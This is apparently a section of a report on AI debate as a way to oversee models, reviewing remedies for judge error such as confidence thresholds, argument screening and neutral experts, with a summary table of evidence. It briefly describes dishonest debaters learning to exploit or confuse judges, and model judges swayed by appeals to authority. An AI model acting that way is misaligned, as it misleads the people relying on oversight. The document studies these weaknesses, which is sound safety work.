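A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Mara told the captain she had never seen the letter." A debater can quote it to argue that Mara knew nothing, although she burns the letter two pages later. The judge will be misled unless the opponent finds and quotes the later passage.

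Some true answers are also hard to prove by quoting. Khan and colleagues noted this difficulty in 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly. In 14%, the right answer depended on a large inference or a guess beyond the text.

Outside a reading test, the source may be wrong, and much of a model's information doesn't come from any single document it could quote. Khan and colleagues suggest that other subjects will need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. A judge can use these checks only if someone has built them and the judge understands the results.

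### Letting the judge decline to decide

A judge can also avoid mistakes by giving no verdict when unsure. In the story debates, human judges stated their confidence in each answer. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%, up from about 88%.

In 1,000 debates, the judge would normally get about 880 right and 120 wrong. With the threshold, the judge decides 650 and gets 611 right and 39 wrong. The rule prevents 81 wrong verdicts but gives up 269 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong verdict is and what happens to the other 350 questions. A developer could send them to an expert, but for the hardest questions there may be no expert to ask.

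Setting a confidence threshold discarded more verdicts in the science debates. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

Thresholds work less well with model judges, which tend to be overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that model judges also reversed their decisions when challenged afterwards, despite reporting high confidence. Appeals to authority were especially effective.

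Training could weaken this protection further. If a debater learns to exploit a mistake that the judge always makes, the judge may be very confident in a wrong verdict. And if a dishonest debater scores better with no verdict than with a loss, training could teach it to confuse the judge.

### Screening out misleading arguments

American courts generally admit relevant evidence, but many of the exceptions exist because people tend to misjudge certain kinds of evidence. For example, a prosecutor usually can't use a defendant's earlier crimes to suggest that he is the sort of person who would commit this one. Jurors might give those crimes too much weight or want to punish him for them again.

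A proposal from 2020 would give AI debate similar rules. Developers could train debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge sees the debate. Courts have long run high-stakes debates, so their rules might be a good starting point for a list of what misleads people.

But the rules of evidence also serve aims other than finding the truth. For instance, clients can keep conversations with their lawyers secret even if those conversations would reveal what happened. The proposal's defenders can reply that finding the truth is a stated goal of the federal rules and that such exceptions are few. A developer could leave them out. That still doesn't show that the remaining rules make verdicts more accurate, because the people who changed them may have been wrong about what causes mistakes.

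A mediator would also have to recognise a misleading argument. Trial judges already have this job with scientific evidence, and in Kovera's experiment they failed to tell flawed studies from a sound one. A mediator who makes similar mistakes could remove an honest debater's best point.

Simple limits on form, such as the word limits in the mathematics experiments, are easier to enforce. A mediator could also remove the false choices and needless jargon that Liu and colleagues studied, but their experiment didn't test whether doing so would remove good arguments too.

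### Neutral experts and joint testimony

American federal courts can appoint an expert whom neither side has chosen. This might help jurors who doubt both sides' experts when they disagree, as jurors did in Levett and Kovera's experiment. But the court has to choose a good expert, and jurors who accept whatever a neutral expert tells them will also accept any mistakes the expert makes.

Courts in Australia and some other countries let opposing experts testify together. The experts answer the same questions and can question each other, so the court can hear where they disagree. In the mock-jury experiments described earlier, each expert testified separately for one side, so those experiments can't show how jurors would respond to joint testimony.

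Elasky and colleagues tested an AI critic that roughly resembled a neutral expert, because it had no assigned side. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at checking solutions.

Joint testimony is more like collaboration, which Jiang and colleagues found worked better than debate with fixed positions. But two collaborating models can agree on something false, and so can experts who settle their differences too easily.

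| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on both sides | Between the debaters | After self-play training, the judge was 4 points more accurate | Both copies may miss the same evidence |
| Prover-estimator debate | Between the debaters, when neither can find a hidden flaw | Mathematical proof, with no experiments on language models | Can reject a true claim whose argument is too delicate |
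| Panels of people | Between debaters and judge | Accuracy rose from 88% to 95–98% in story debates; smaller gain in science debates | Can't correct a bias that the judges share |
| Panels of models | Between debaters and judge | No significant gain in science debates | Models make the same mistakes, and minority judges give up right answers |
| Questions from the judge | Between the debaters, and between debaters and judge | No gain for people and a loss for models in story debates | The judge may not know what to ask |
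| Another reply from a debater | Between debaters and judge | Partly made up for a weaker judge (Kenton and colleagues) | Brought no benefit with the normal judge |
| Verified quotations | Between debaters and judge, when the judge lacks a text | Model judges were less accurate without them (Khan and colleagues) | A real quotation can mislead |
| Confidence threshold | Between debaters and judge | Accuracy rose from 88% to 94% in story debates | Left 35% of questions undecided; models are overconfident |
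| Screening out arguments | Between debaters and judge | Word limits curbed a critic's long attacks; the wider proposal came without a test | Can block honest arguments |
| Explaining a flaw step by step | Between debaters and judge | Visual demonstrations helped mock jurors in one experiment; cross-examination helped with some flaws | Cross-examination failed when jurors lacked background knowledge |
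| Checking that the critic is better than the judge | Between debaters and judge | Debate helped in the three pairings that passed and not in the two that failed (Elasky and colleagues) | Needs similar problems with known answers |
| Neutral experts or joint testimony | Between debaters and judge | Indirect, from AI critics without an assigned side and from models that collaborated | The judge may accept a shared or unchallenged mistake |
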